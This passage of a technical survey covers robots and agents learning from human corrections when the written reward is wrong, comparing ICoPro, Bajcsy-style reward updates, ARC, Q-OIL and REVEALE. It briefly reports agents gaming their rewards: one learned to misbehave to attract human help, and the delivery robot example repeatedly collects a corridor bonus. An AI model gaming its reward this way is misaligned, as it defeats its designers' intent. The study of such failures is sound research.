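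In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a robot has to stay close to the human's average action in states where the human acts consistently, but has more freedom to follow the reward where the human's actions vary. A separate weight for each state enforces this limit, rising while the robot is outside it. This would suit a designer who sends the robot down the corridor every time. However, someone with a false belief may repeatedly make the same wrong correction. Zhao and colleagues gave their robots a correct reward, 10 for success and a small penalty for every other step, so they did not test the method on a misspecified one.

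*OHP-RL* (2026) makes the opposite criticism, that methods that only partly imitate human interventions weaken the interventions' influence on the policy. An algorithm can't determine from a disagreement alone whether the reward or the person is wrong. ICoPro weights the reward and margin losses equally. Jiang and colleagues suggest changing the weights if one source seems less reliable, but someone then has to judge in advance which source that is.

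### Highway driving with faulty rewards

The highway experiments are the better test of whether ICoPro can make up for a wrong reward. The agent drives among 40 other vehicles on a five-lane road and can change lane left or right, speed up, slow down, or carry on. Jiang and colleagues wrote one reward for training a simulated labeller and four others that leave out or reweight parts of the first.

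| Reward | Lane change | High speed | Low speed | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller's | 0.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.7 |
| First | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

They rescaled all the rewards except the fourth to run from −1 to 1. As a result, the third reward gives 1 for every step without a crash, while the fourth gives nothing until a crash occurs.

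With 1,500 corrections in 150,000 steps, ICoPro quickly learned to drive like the labeller under the different rewards. Rainbow, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm that ICoPro builds on, had only the written reward. Its results were unstable, and it often settled on poor driving. Some of the rewards left out things the labeller wanted, and the corrections supplied this missing information.

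Jiang and colleagues also adapted several earlier methods to the same schedule of corrections. One was HG-DAgger, which Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) designed for driving. In HG-DAgger, a human takes the wheel when the car seems to be in danger, and the car learns only by imitating what the human does until handing back control. Averaged over the different rewards, all the methods that used corrections matched the labeller's speed and lane changes about equally well. But ICoPro and the adapted DQfD had clearly fewer crashes and covered more distance than HG-DAgger and PVP.

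ICoPro and DQfD did about equally well, although the DQfD version lacked the separate second phase and the pseudo-labels. Removing either feature from ICoPro also made little difference on the highway. The improvement over the written reward therefore seems to come mainly from combining the margin loss with the reward losses, which DQfD already did. ICoPro's added features mattered more in the Atari games.

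### Atari games

In Atari games, the agent sees only the screen and has up to 18 actions. Jiang and colleagues used the sign of each change in the game's score as the written reward and measured success by the real score. The sign leaves out the size of the change. In the game Hero, rescuing a miner is worth 1,000 points and shooting a creature is worth 50, but the written reward is 1 for both.

However, the simulated labellers had learned from these same signs, so they had no information about what the written reward left out of the real score. Each labeller was a Rainbow agent that had trained for longer than ICoPro. In Boxing, it had trained for 10 million steps, compared with ICoPro's 500,000. The Atari results therefore show how quickly an agent can learn from a more experienced one, but they provide little evidence about repairing a wrong reward.

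The table gives average scores. In most games, the large budget was 8,000 corrections and the small one 2,000. The large and small budgets were 2,000 and 500 in Boxing, and 16,000 and 8,000 in Hero. No budget exceeded 1% of the agent's steps.

| Game | Labeller | Rainbow | DQfD version, large budget | ICoPro, large budget | ICoPro, small budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 1,155 | 1,275 | 1,167 |
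| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 42 | 62 | 61 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 18,445 | 20,030 | 19,969 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 4,176 | 4,818 | 3,368 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,080 | 2,360 | 1,737 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 17,814 | 23,344 | 17,863 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 2,734 | 3,188 | 2,559 |

With the large budget, ICoPro did better than Rainbow and the DQfD version in all seven games. Jiang and colleagues say it matched the labeller in every game but Hero. They count a score as a match if it is within one standard deviation of the labeller's average, so Battlezone counts even though ICoPro's score is 18% lower than the labeller's.

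Corrections did not always help. In Hero, ICoPro with 8,000 corrections scored lower than Rainbow with none, and so did every other method that used corrections, even with 16,000. The corrections may not be the only reason, because Rainbow also differs from ICoPro in how it explores and which past steps it replays.

ICoPro's two new features, the second phase and the pseudo-labels, were both useful in these games. Without the second phase, the score in Hero fell from 23,344 to 8,398 with the large budget, and the score in Boxing fell from 61 to 19 with the small one. In Battlezone, however, the version without this phase did slightly better with the small budget. Without pseudo-labels, the Boxing score fell to 48 with the large budget and 41 with the small one. That version also gives the real corrections their full weight instead of half, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the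 pseudo-labels.

PVP did badly in most games, and adding the written reward made it even worse in some. PVP sets the Q-values of corrected actions to +1 and −1, which may be far from the returns that the agent can earn. For the delivery robot, it would pull the corridor's value towards 1 and the shortcut's towards −1, while the written reward would pull them towards 6 and 8. The margin loss avoids this problem because it depends only on the difference between two Q-values.

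### Wrong corrections

Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro with two kinds of bad corrections. First, they replaced some of the labeller's corrections with random actions in highway driving, Boxing and Seaquest. ICoPro performed well as long as fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random. When half were random, it could still perform significantly better than a labeller who acted at random half the time.

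Random errors are easy to overcome because they spread over many actions. If half the corrections in a game with 18 actions are random, the right action still gets about 53% of the corrections in similar states, and each wrong action gets less than 3%. A person with a mistaken belief, like the participants in the Elfie trial who misjudged the ice, would instead keep making the same mistake.

The second test used weaker labellers in the Atari games, which chose both states and actions less well. ICoPro still did better than the labeller in most cases, but more corrections from these labellers tended to make the results worse, which was not generally the case when the errors were random. ICoPro could outperform the labellers because the written reward was a good guide to the score. A reward that is also wrong cannot make up for the labeller's mistakes in this way.

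Even the weaker simulated labellers checked every step in a segment and corrected the one where, by their own Q-values, the agent's action lost the most value. A person has to find that step by eye and may pick one that comes too late. Suppose the designer notices the problem only when the robot is on the wet floor, and corrects it to turn back. There, going on is worth 9 and turning back is worth 7. With a margin of 1, the correction changes these values to 7.5 and 8.5. Entering the shortcut is then worth 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, which is still more than the corridor's 6, so the robot would keep stepping onto the wet floor and backing off.

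In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied when real people choose to correct a robot. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm on three tasks and could take over at any time. They tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, not when its action was worst. Their action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked six learning algorithms, first with four real people and then with simulated correctors. A simulated corrector that reacted to bad actions produced a different ranking from the real people and made HG-DAgger look better than it was. Jiang and colleagues' rankings might therefore change with real labellers, though not necessarily to ICoPro's disadvantage. Jiang and colleagues' labellers look at recorded segments and can take their time, which should make it easier to find the right step.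 But Kelly and colleagues expect people to name better actions when they are in control of the machine and can feel how it responds. Being in control probably matters more for choosing a steering angle than for choosing between two lanes.

### Corrections from real people

Jiang and colleagues also ran a small study with human labellers, who gave 500 corrections in highway driving and 500 in the video game Pong. The labellers read a page of instructions and watched an example video, but did not have to play the game first. The table compares ICoPro with an agent that only imitated the same corrections.

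| | ICoPro | Imitation only |
|---|---|---|
| Pong score (from −21 to 21) | 7.83 | −11.26 |
| Highway: average speed (maximum 30) | 29.02 | 27.90 |
| Highway: share of drives with a crash | 22% | 41% |

These results support using both sources, since 500 corrections were far too few to learn either task by imitation. The highway reward penalised only crashes, and Jiang and colleagues report that Rainbow could never learn to drive so fast from that reward alone, so the corrections added something that the reward lacked. But the car still crashed on more than a fifth of its drives, even though the reward penalised crashes. Labellers were instructed to drive as fast as possible while avoiding crashes, and it is not clear that they would have been happy with this trade-off.

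In Pong, the human corrections changed the agent's playing style. The simulated labeller tended to hit the ball with the corner of the paddle, while the agent trained by people used more of the paddle, as a person would. The score does not reward this style, so the agent could learn it only from the corrections. This style may have lowered the agent's score. With the simulated labeller, ICoPro needed only 375 corrections to reach a full score.

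### What the method requires

ICoPro works only with a finite set of actions, because the margin loss compares the named action with every alternative. A robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction has infinitely many possible actions. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) points out that an agent searching such a range for the highest Q-value tends to find actions it has never tried and whose value it overestimates.

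The person also has to know a better action. This is easier than demonstrating a whole task, and the delivery designer could do it easily. It is much harder when the actions mean little to a person. Peng and colleagues mention a simulated walking robot controlled by setting the exact torque at each joint. A person could tell which of two walks looks better but could not name the right torques.

Someone must also be available throughout training, since the agent in Jiang and colleagues' experiments waits for corrections in every round. At ten seconds each, 500 corrections take less than an hour and a half, but 8,000 take about 22 hours. Jiang and colleagues chose the segments to correct at random and suggest that choosing them better could reduce the number of corrections needed. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) cut human interventions by 57% in a related setting. They trained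 a model to detect when a robot has stopped making progress and steer it back to states with a high value. If such a model took its values from a misspecified written reward, it could fail to intervene when a delivery robot crossed the wet floor, because the robot would appear to be doing well.

There is also no theory of when two imperfect sources will correct each other, and Jiang and colleagues leave that question for future work. In the dock calculation, the source with more weight at a state determines the result there, whether it is right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues expect the two sources' errors to fall in different places, which is plausible for the delivery, where the designer sees the wet floor and the reward omits it. But a designer who overlooked something when writing the reward might overlook it again when watching the robot.

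Finally, ICoPro produces a policy but leaves the written reward unchanged. Each correction covers one state and whatever other states the network treats as similar, so the agent may find another way to exploit the same fault. For example, the designer's bonus of 3 for entering the first corridor cell made the robot go back and forth between that cell and the dock. If the designer corrects the robot to continue past the first cell, it can step into the second cell, turn round and collect the bonus again, so the designer has to correct it there too. Removing the bonus would fix both problems. A company that trained a new robot on the same reward for another building would also need someone to repeat the corrections, whereas a wet-floor penalty in the reward would apply wherever the robot could detect a wet floor.

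## What a correction reveals and when it misleads

ICoPro treats a correction as the right action to copy. Some researchers instead treat it as evidence about the reward, from which the robot could learn a penalty for wet floors everywhere. Others use it only to find where the robot's behaviour needs improvement, and use the reward to determine what the robot should do there.

### Copying the action

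A robot that copies people's corrections can do only as well as the actions they supply. Teegavarapu and colleagues scored the corrections in their study by dividing the number of steps the robot would need to reach the goal after the person's action by the number it would need after the best action. The best action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Corrections averaged 3.16, while demonstrations of a task from the start averaged 1.91. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot finished farther from the goal than it started.

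This score would wrongly penalize a person who wants something the reward omits. The designer's correction at the dock would score 2, because the corridor takes four steps and the shortcut takes two, even though the designer wants the corridor. But the study's tasks were simple pick-and-place and assembly jobs with little else to care about, so most of the shortfall was probably real.

A good corrective action can teach the wrong lesson if it comes late. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, give the example of a robot that drifts off its path until a person steers it away from a tree. The robot learns to avoid trees but not to stay on the path. To measure the effect, they trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equal-sized sets of corrections generated by a program. The average reward was 4,165 when the corrections came promptly,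 3,714 with a moderate delay and 3,343 with a long one.

One remedy is to ask the person, after each takeover, to rate how late it was on a four-level scale, from a minor mistake to a crash that the person could not prevent. A stretch of behaviour that provoked a takeover must contain more error than one that an equally or more alert person let pass. From many such comparisons, the method learns a cost for each action. The robot then copies the corrections and also avoids high-cost actions.

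In a highway simulator with human experts, 34% of drives ended in a crash or off the road with this method, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The method learned from more than 2,200 takeovers there. It helped less in two driving tasks with fewer takeovers, reducing the rate from 36% to 24% at a roundabout and from 45% to 40% at an intersection. It also depended on honest reports of alertness. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' reports with the alertness level they had asked the experts to aim for, the highway rate rose to 58%.

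This approach could help a designer who reacts only once the delivery robot is on the wet floor, because a learned penalty can also apply to the robot's earlier step into the shortcut.

### Learning reward weights from a push

Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, consider a robot arm that carries a mug too high above a table. A person pushes the arm down. A conventional arm yields to the push and then returns to its original path, so the person has to keep pushing. Their robot instead revises its reward during the task:

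1. It plans the best path under its current reward, a weighted sum of features such as height above the table.
2. When the person pushes, it bends the planned path smoothly in the direction of the push. The bent path is its guess at what the person wants.
3. It adds up each feature along both paths.
4. It updates the weights and plans again.

The update rule is

new weights = old weights + α × [Φ(corrected path) − Φ(planned path)],

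where Φ is the list of feature totals and α sets the size of the step. If the corrected path has more of a feature, the weight of that feature rises.

The rule comes from noisily rational choice. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to push towards paths with a higher reward and prefer small pushes. After some approximations, the most probable weights θ are those that maximise

θ · [Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)] − ‖θ − old weights‖² / (2α).

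The first term favours weights that make the correction look like a large improvement, and the second keeps the weights near their previous values. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update rule.

Suppose the delivery robot has a feature for crossing the wet floor, with a weight of 0, and the designer pushes the robot from the shortcut towards the corridor. With α = 0.5, the weights change as follows.

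| Feature | Planned path | Corrected path | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Steps | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Wet-floor crossings | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The corridor is now worth 10 and the shortcut 9.5, so the robot takes the corridor. But it has also learned that steps carry no penalty, so it no longer has a reason to hurry. The rule treats the two extra steps as something the designer wanted, when the designer only tolerated them.

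Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, try to prevent such unintended learning by assuming that each push is about one feature. Their robot picks the feature that changed most. The delivery robot would wrongly pick steps, which changed by 2, over crossings, which changed by 1. If it counted steps in tens, it would pick crossings. Losey and colleagues scale their features to run from 0 to 1, which makes the comparison fairer but can't guarantee the right choice.

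Bajcsy and colleagues tested the original rule with ten people and a real robot arm. Participants had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it lower or keep it away from a laptop. They spent significantly less effort and time pushing an arm that learned from their pushes than one that only yielded to them, and the learning arm did the tasks better. On average, they rated the learning arm's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 out of 7, and the other arm's at 1.7. But the researchers had shown participants the desired path beforehand and had given the robot the relevant features, so the study tested how well people can convey a preference they already know through features the robot already has.

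A person can avoid some of the ambiguity by changing the scene instead of the path. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) have the robot replay the same motion in virtual or augmented reality while a person moves the objects around it. Because the motion doesn't change, only the moved object can explain the edit. They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a harmless cup beside it. None of their models learned from corrections to the robot's path that the laptop was the problem, but one of the four learned roughly the right feature from edits that moved the laptop away.

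In a virtual copy of the delivery building, the designer could drag the wet patch out of the robot's way. The number of steps would stay the same, so the update rule would change only the wet-floor weight. With α = 0.5, one edit would lower the weight to −0.5, and it would take five to bring it below −2 and send the robot down the corridor. An edit can therefore identify the feature without showing how much it matters. Ngui and colleagues plan to learn how much a feature matters from edits that make a scene only just acceptable. They produced all the edits themselves and have not yet run a study with users.

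### When the robot lacks the feature that matters

If the delivery robot has no feature for wetness, the designer's push changes only the number of steps. The first correction raises the step weight from −1 to 0, and both routes are then worth 10. If the robot takes the shortcut again and the designer corrects it again, the weight rises to +1. The corridor is now worth 14 and the shortcut 12, but the robot would earn even more reward by wandering around the building forever.

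*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem with a robot arm. A person pushes the arm away from their body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also happens to bring the arm closer to the table, so the robot learns to stay near the table.

Their solution is to check whether the push was an efficient way to change the features that the robot knows. The robot works out the smallest push that would have changed those features by the same amount, and then computes

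confidence = k / [2 × (‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)],

where k is the number of directions in which a person can push.

Suppose an arm moves in two directions and its reward depends only on its height. A person pushes it 1 unit down and 3 units sideways. A push of 1 unit down would have changed the height just as much, so the confidence is 2 / [2 × (10 − 1)], or about 0.11. If the person had pushed it 1 unit down and 0.2 units sideways, the confidence would be 25.

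To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to correct specific features of an arm's motion, then computed the confidence with and without each feature in the robot's list. Confidence was close to zero when the feature was missing. When the robot knew the feature, confidence was significantly higher on average but varied more, because some people pushed less accurately than others. The robot uses these data to estimate the probability that a correction concerns a feature it knows, and multiplies the weight update by roughly that probability.

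In a second study with 12 participants, this reduced unintended learning when the relevant feature was missing and did no measurable harm when it was present. Participants noticed the reduction, but they did not rate the cautious robot significantly better at doing the task as they wanted, perhaps because a robot that ignores a correction still hasn't learned what the person meant. If the delivery robot gave the designer's push a 10% chance of being relevant, its step weight would move only from −1 to −0.9. It would avoid the absurd lesson about steps, but it would keep crossing the wet floor because the shortcut would still be worth 8.2 and the corridor 6.4.

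To do better, the robot has to find out what is wrong with its features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a missing feature from one that the robot learned in a different setting. For example, a robot might have learned to avoid a laptop that was always in the same place. If someone moves the laptop and then corrects the robot near it, none of the robot's features explains the correction.

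The robot shifts its planned path and the corrected one back to where the laptop used to be, then recomputes the confidence for each feature. If a feature now explains the correction well, the robot concludes that the feature belongs to the laptop and moves it to the laptop's new position. If none does, it concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it one. In a simulation with a laptop and a vase, the shifted correction lowered the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and left the vase feature at zero, so the robot correctly linked the correction to the laptop. Lourenço and colleagues illustrated the method with this example but did not measure how often it gives the right diagnosis.

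A third possible cause of low confidence is a clumsy push. In the numerical example, the 3 units sideways could be a slip or a wish to keep the arm away from someone. The formula gives 0.11 in both cases because it depends only on the size of the push and the size of the smallest alternative. This matters little for the 2018 method, which learns less whatever the cause, but more for the 2023 method, where a clumsy push could make the robot ask for a feature it already has. Lourenço and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

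*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) warns that a robot may also make the opposite mistake and treat a missing feature as slight noise, especially if it has many other features that could explain the push. The paper suggests gathering much more human input, until no set of feature weights can explain all of it. Repetition should also help distinguish a missing feature from a slip by the person, though not from a false belief the person holds.

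### Letting the reward choose the adjustment

Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026), in *When, Where, and What to Correct*, avoid having to interpret the correction so precisely. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), improves a robot that does most of a task well but fails at a step that needs precision, such as fitting a marker into a groove. It leaves the original policy unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to it:

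action = original action + gate × adjustment.

The gate is 1 when the adjustment is on and 0 otherwise. For each task, a person watches 8 to 10 attempts and nudges the arm with a handheld controller when necessary. ARC uses these nudges to determine when and in which directions to adjust.

To decide when to switch on, a classifier learns to recognise the five time steps before each nudge. Singh and colleagues also tried training it on the steps during a nudge, but by then the person has already changed the robot's position. That version never switched on in ten unassisted attempts, while the version trained on the earlier steps switched on in all ten. But on the marker task, the version trained on the earlier steps anticipated only 17 of 36 nudges not seen in training.

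To find the directions, ARC looks for patterns in how the nudges moved the arm's seven joints. Two or three combined movements accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of the nudges in each task. The robot then practises adjustments along these directions on its own, and reinforcement learning picks the ones that earn the most task reward.

The table shows the number of successes in 12 attempts on a real robot. The copying method learned to reproduce the nudges and used the same gate as ARC.

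| Task | Original policy | Copying the nudges | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking trays | 7 | 3 | 12 |
| Inserting a marker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Stacking cups | 2 | 3 | 8 |

Overall, ARC raised the success rate from 33.3% to 75.0%, although the improvement on the marker task alone could be due to chance. Copying did slightly worse than making no adjustment. ARC had two other advantages over copying, since it also practised on its own and searched only a few directions. Singh and colleagues trained a copying method restricted to the same directions. Its typical adjustment was 3.7 times as large as ARC's, but they don't report how often it succeeded.

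ARC would not repair the delivery reward. The designer's nudges at the dock would teach it to adjust there, along a line from the shortcut to the corridor, but it doesn't record which way the designer pushed. It tries both directions and picks the one with the higher reward. Since the reward is 8 for the shortcut and 6 for the corridor, the robot would keep crossing the wet floor. Ignoring the direction of the push is sensible when the reward is right and people are clumsy, but the robot needs to know the direction when the reward is wrong.

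Q-OIL, a learning method from Teegavarapu and colleagues, has a milder form of this weakness. It gives the robot a bonus for steps taken under human control, which encourages it to explore where people steer it. A separate estimate of future reward leaves out the bonus, which would otherwise make the mistakes that led to a takeover look valuable too, much as Peng and colleagues' agent learned to misbehave to attract human help. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence and the policy depends mainly on the task reward, though a small imitation term remains. With the delivery reward, the designer might have to keep intervening, because the robot would tend to drift back to the shortcut whenever the interventions stopped.

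With a sound reward, Q-OIL can save people a lot of work. In one test, a two-armed robot had to put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack. Training with Q-OIL took 17 human takeovers, and the robot then completed the task in half of its attempts. Training with a standard mix of imitation and reinforcement learning took 36 takeovers, and the robot never completed the task. In a second task, pouring coffee beans, people were in control for 10.7% of the training steps with Q-OIL and 23.8% with the standard mix. The robot then succeeded in seven of ten attempts with Q-OIL and three of ten with the standard mix.

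### When a person can supply a usable correction

A person has to notice a mistake in time to correct it. In Zhu and colleagues' driving tasks, even attentive experts sometimes failed to intervene in time because some reacted too slowly and others waited to see whether the car would recover. Zhu and colleagues expect people to intervene later as they come to trust a robot. But in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) cite their own earlier finding that people tend to step in sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems competent. The effect of trust may therefore depend on the task.

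Wang and colleagues also show that the timing of a correction is informative. They trained a model to predict when people would correct a robot arm, using features such as the arm's progress and how directly it moved towards the goal. They then inverted the model with Bayes' rule to find the goals that would best explain a correction at a particular moment. This helped to infer the person's goal at the start of a correction, but added little once the person had let go of the arm and its final position was known.

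How good the person's action has to be depends on how the robot uses it. A robot that copies the action needs it to be right for the state and to fit the rest of the robot's plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues point out that a person may grasp an object from the left while the robot is learning to grasp it from the right, and that a mixture of the two can be worse than either. The rule of Bajcsy and colleagues needs only a path that is better than the robot's, if the robot has the right features. ARC needs even less from the person, only the moment and the rough line of movement, but it relies more on the reward.

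Finally, the person needs a way to act that the robot can translate into its own actions. Zhu and colleagues used human experts for driving, which takes only steering and acceleration, but a program for the humanoid, which was too hard for people to control. Teegavarapu and colleagues let people move the simulated robot's hand and open or close its gripper, but not rotate the hand, to make corrections faster and more consistent. If the delivery designer picked the robot up and carried it over the wet floor, the robot could not copy the action, because it cannot lift itself. It might still learn to avoid wet floors by comparing the path it had planned with the one it took, if wetness was among its features.

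## Using feature attributions to find and repair a wrong reward

A designer who inspected the reward itself might notice the missing wet-floor penalty before the robot moved, instead of waiting to correct its actions. Mahmud and colleagues built this kind of inspection into a framework called REVEALE. The agent first learns a reward from ranked pairs of trajectories, rather than starting from a written reward. It then explains the learned reward with feature attributions, and a person called the tester approves or rejects the explanation and helps repair the reward.

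A learned reward can be wrong because several rewards fit the same data. Mahmud and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose data show drivers stopping for people who are walking dogs. The car might learn to stop for people with dogs, for people or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. If it learns to stop only for people with dogs, it may not stop for a dog on its own. More data from the same streets would not help if dogs there never walk alone. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's later summary of the work, gives a sample explanation for this car. In a scene with a person and two dogs, the combination of person and dogs scores 0.5, but dogs alone score only 0.15. A tester can see from the low score that the car might ignore a lone dog, even though the scene doesn't contain one.

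### Gradient, LIME and saliency

REVEALE can use three kinds of attribution:

- The gradient shows how fast the reward changes as each feature increases.
- LIME fits a simple linear model to the rewards of many states near the one in question, and reports that model's weights.
- A saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient, so it shows how much a feature matters but not whether it raises or lowers the reward.

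If the reward is a weighted sum of features, R(s) = w·φ(s), the gradient and LIME both return the weights w in every state. A tester can therefore read the delivery robot's wet-floor weight while the robot is in a dry corridor. The wet-floor feature contributes nothing to the reward there, but the gradient still shows how much a wet floor would add or subtract, so the tester can find a fault without seeing the situation in which it does harm.

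A neural network's gradient can differ from state to state, so its gradient in the corridor may be of little use for predicting how the network would score a wet floor.

### From ranked trajectories to an approved reward

The algorithm, which Mahmud and colleagues call iterative learning and verification, takes a set of ranked trajectory pairs D and a set of test states. It then works as follows:

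1. Compute a posterior over rewards from the rankings, and take the most probable reward.
2. At each test state, show the tester the reward given there and its feature attribution.
3. If the tester approves, store the attribution as correct.
4. If the tester rejects it, ask for the exact attribution. If the tester cannot give one, draw another reward from the posterior, explain it too, and ask which of the two explanations is better.
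5. Update the posterior with all the feedback, C, and repeat until the most probable reward passes every test.

The first posterior comes from Bayesian REX, which Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) developed in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. It applies the noisily rational formula to each ranking and multiplies the results to get P(D | R), the probability of all the rankings if the reward is R. For each candidate reward, Bayesian REX only adds up the reward along the recorded trajectories, which is much faster than working out the best policy, as earlier Bayesian methods had to. On Atari games, it produced 100,000 samples from the posterior in five minutes on a laptop.

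The feedback on explanations then enters through Bayes' rule:

P(R | D, C) ∝ P(C | R) × P(D | R) × P(R).

For linear rewards, P(C | R) is zero unless R satisfies every piece of feedback, and all the rewards that do satisfy it get the same value. Let X_R(s) be the attribution of reward R at state s, and let dist measure how different two attributions are. An exact attribution X* from the tester requires

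dist(X*, X_R(s)) = 0,

and a judgement that the explanation of R₁ is better than that of R₂ requires

dist(X_R₁(s), X_R(s)) < dist(X_R₂(s), X_R(s)).

The feedback therefore removes rewards that fit the trajectories but give the wrong reasons, and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

### Explaining the delivery reward

Suppose the delivery robot's reward has separate weights for delivering the parcel, taking a step and crossing the wet floor, and the intended weights are (10, −1, −4). Under these weights, the corridor is worth 6 and the shortcut 4. Someone has ranked a quick delivery above a slow one, and a slow one above a trip with no delivery, but all the ranked trips come from a building where the shortcut is locked. The rankings therefore give information about only the first two weights.

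The robot's most probable reward is (10, −1, 0), and the tester rejects it. The robot then draws (10, −1, −5) from the posterior as an alternative. The tester picks the alternative because its Euclidean distance from the intended weights is 1, compared with 4 for the first reward.

If the first two weights are settled, this choice rules out every reward with a wet-floor weight above −2.5, the midpoint between 0 and −5. The robot takes the corridor whenever the weight is below −2, so a single answer is enough to change its route without anyone having to see it cross the wet floor.

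The robot was lucky in its choice of alternative. If the intended weight had been −2.2, the corridor would still have been the better route, but the tester would have picked (10, −1, 0), because 0 is closer to −2.2 than −5 is. The robot would then have needed to ask more questions to recover. The tester ranks explanations by how similar they are to the right one, and the most similar explanation does not always lead to the most similar behaviour.

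The algorithm would keep asking anyway, because a strict tester also rejects −5. If the next alternative is −3.5, the tester prefers it, so the weight must lie between −4.25 and −2.5. Every weight in that range leads to the corridor, so the second answer makes no difference in this building. A strict tester might never approve a reward, since a random draw almost never hits −4 exactly. The procedure therefore needs a limit on the number of questions or a tester who accepts near misses. Accepting near misses causes a smaller problem, because the algorithm treats an approved explanation as exact. If the tester accepts −5 as good enough, the algorithm sets the weight to exactly −5.

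### How quickly explanations narrow the choice

Mahmud and colleagues prove that one exact gradient explanation is enough to identify the intended reward when the reward is linear, because the explanation is the list of weights. This result has little practical use, since anyone who could give the exact weights could have written the reward. They call this the ideal case and expect exact attributions to be hard to get outside simple tasks.

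Rankings are easier to give. According to another of their results, removing x% of the candidate rewards takes, on average,

k = log₂(1 / (1 − x/100))

rankings of randomly generated gradient explanations. Each ranking halves the candidates, so removing 90% takes about 4 rankings and removing 99% about 7. The result assumes that the explanations are random vectors, and Mahmud and colleagues remark that this may not hold in practice. In the algorithm they come from the posterior, so the two explanations in a pair will often be similar in the features that the trajectories have already settled.

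The formula comes from Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), who proved it for rankings of trajectories in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*. They regard truly random comparisons as infeasible in practice. Their proof also assumes that each new ranking removes half of the remaining wrong rewards, a simplification that matters when there are few features. The rewards that survive the first few rankings tend to resemble the intended one, so a random comparison is less likely to tell them apart from it.

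If a candidate's weights point at an angle θ from the intended direction, a random ranking fails to rule it out with probability 1 − θ/180°. That probability is 50% for a candidate at a right angle and 90% for one only 18° away. With three weights, and candidates spread evenly over all directions, removing 90% of them takes 6 rankings instead of the 4 expected from the halving rule, and removing 99% takes 21 instead of 7. The halving rule becomes accurate with many features, because most directions are then nearly at right angles to the intended one.

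Saliency maps leave a different ambiguity because they show the size of each reward weight but not its sign. With d features, up to 2^d rewards can fit the same map. An exact saliency explanation of the intended delivery reward is (10, 1, 4), which fits eight rewards. The ranked trips show that deliveries are good and extra steps are bad, which leaves (10, −1, −4) and (10, −1, 4). Under the second reward, the shortcut is worth 12 and the robot heads for the wet floor. More saliency maps cannot determine the sign of the wet-floor weight, because both rewards produce the same map in every state.

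### Training a neural reward

When the reward is a neural network, sampling a posterior that satisfies hard constraints takes too much computation. Mahmud and colleagues instead train a single network to minimise

L = L_data + λ × L_explanation.

The first term is low when the network ranks the trajectories as the person did. The second term depends on the feedback. For exact attributions, it adds up the distances between the network's attributions and the tester's. For a ranked pair, it is

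−log [exp(−α × D₁) / (exp(−α × D₁) + exp(−α × D₂))],

where D₁ is the distance from the network's attribution to the better explanation, D₂ is the distance to the worse one, and α sets how strongly the difference counts. This is the noisily rational formula again, with closeness to an explanation in place of reward.

For the tester's choice of (10, −1, −5) over (10, −1, 0), with α = 1, a network whose attribution is still (10, −1, 0) has a loss of about 5. The loss is about 0.05 at the intended weights and about 0.007 at a wet-floor weight of −5. One ranking therefore tends to push the wet-floor weight past its target, and other rankings have to pull it back.

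This version also tolerates mistakes better. A wrong ranking raises the loss of the intended reward but doesn't exclude it.

### Results in five simulated tasks

Mahmud and colleagues tested REVEALE on five tasks in which the training data did not determine which feature mattered or whether it was good or bad.

- In WaterWorld, the agent should stay out of water. The water was always in the same places during training, so the agent could mistake a dislike of water for a dislike of those places.
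- DogWalk is the example of the car that has to stop for people and for dogs.
- LavaLand follows the grid world from the work on inverse reward design, with a lava feature that is always off in the training data.
- In AVNav, a car picks a route. Good mobile reception is desirable, but in the data the roads that had it also tended to have many accidents.
- In CoinRush, the agent collects coins and avoids enemies, whose colours are fixed in training but can change in the test.

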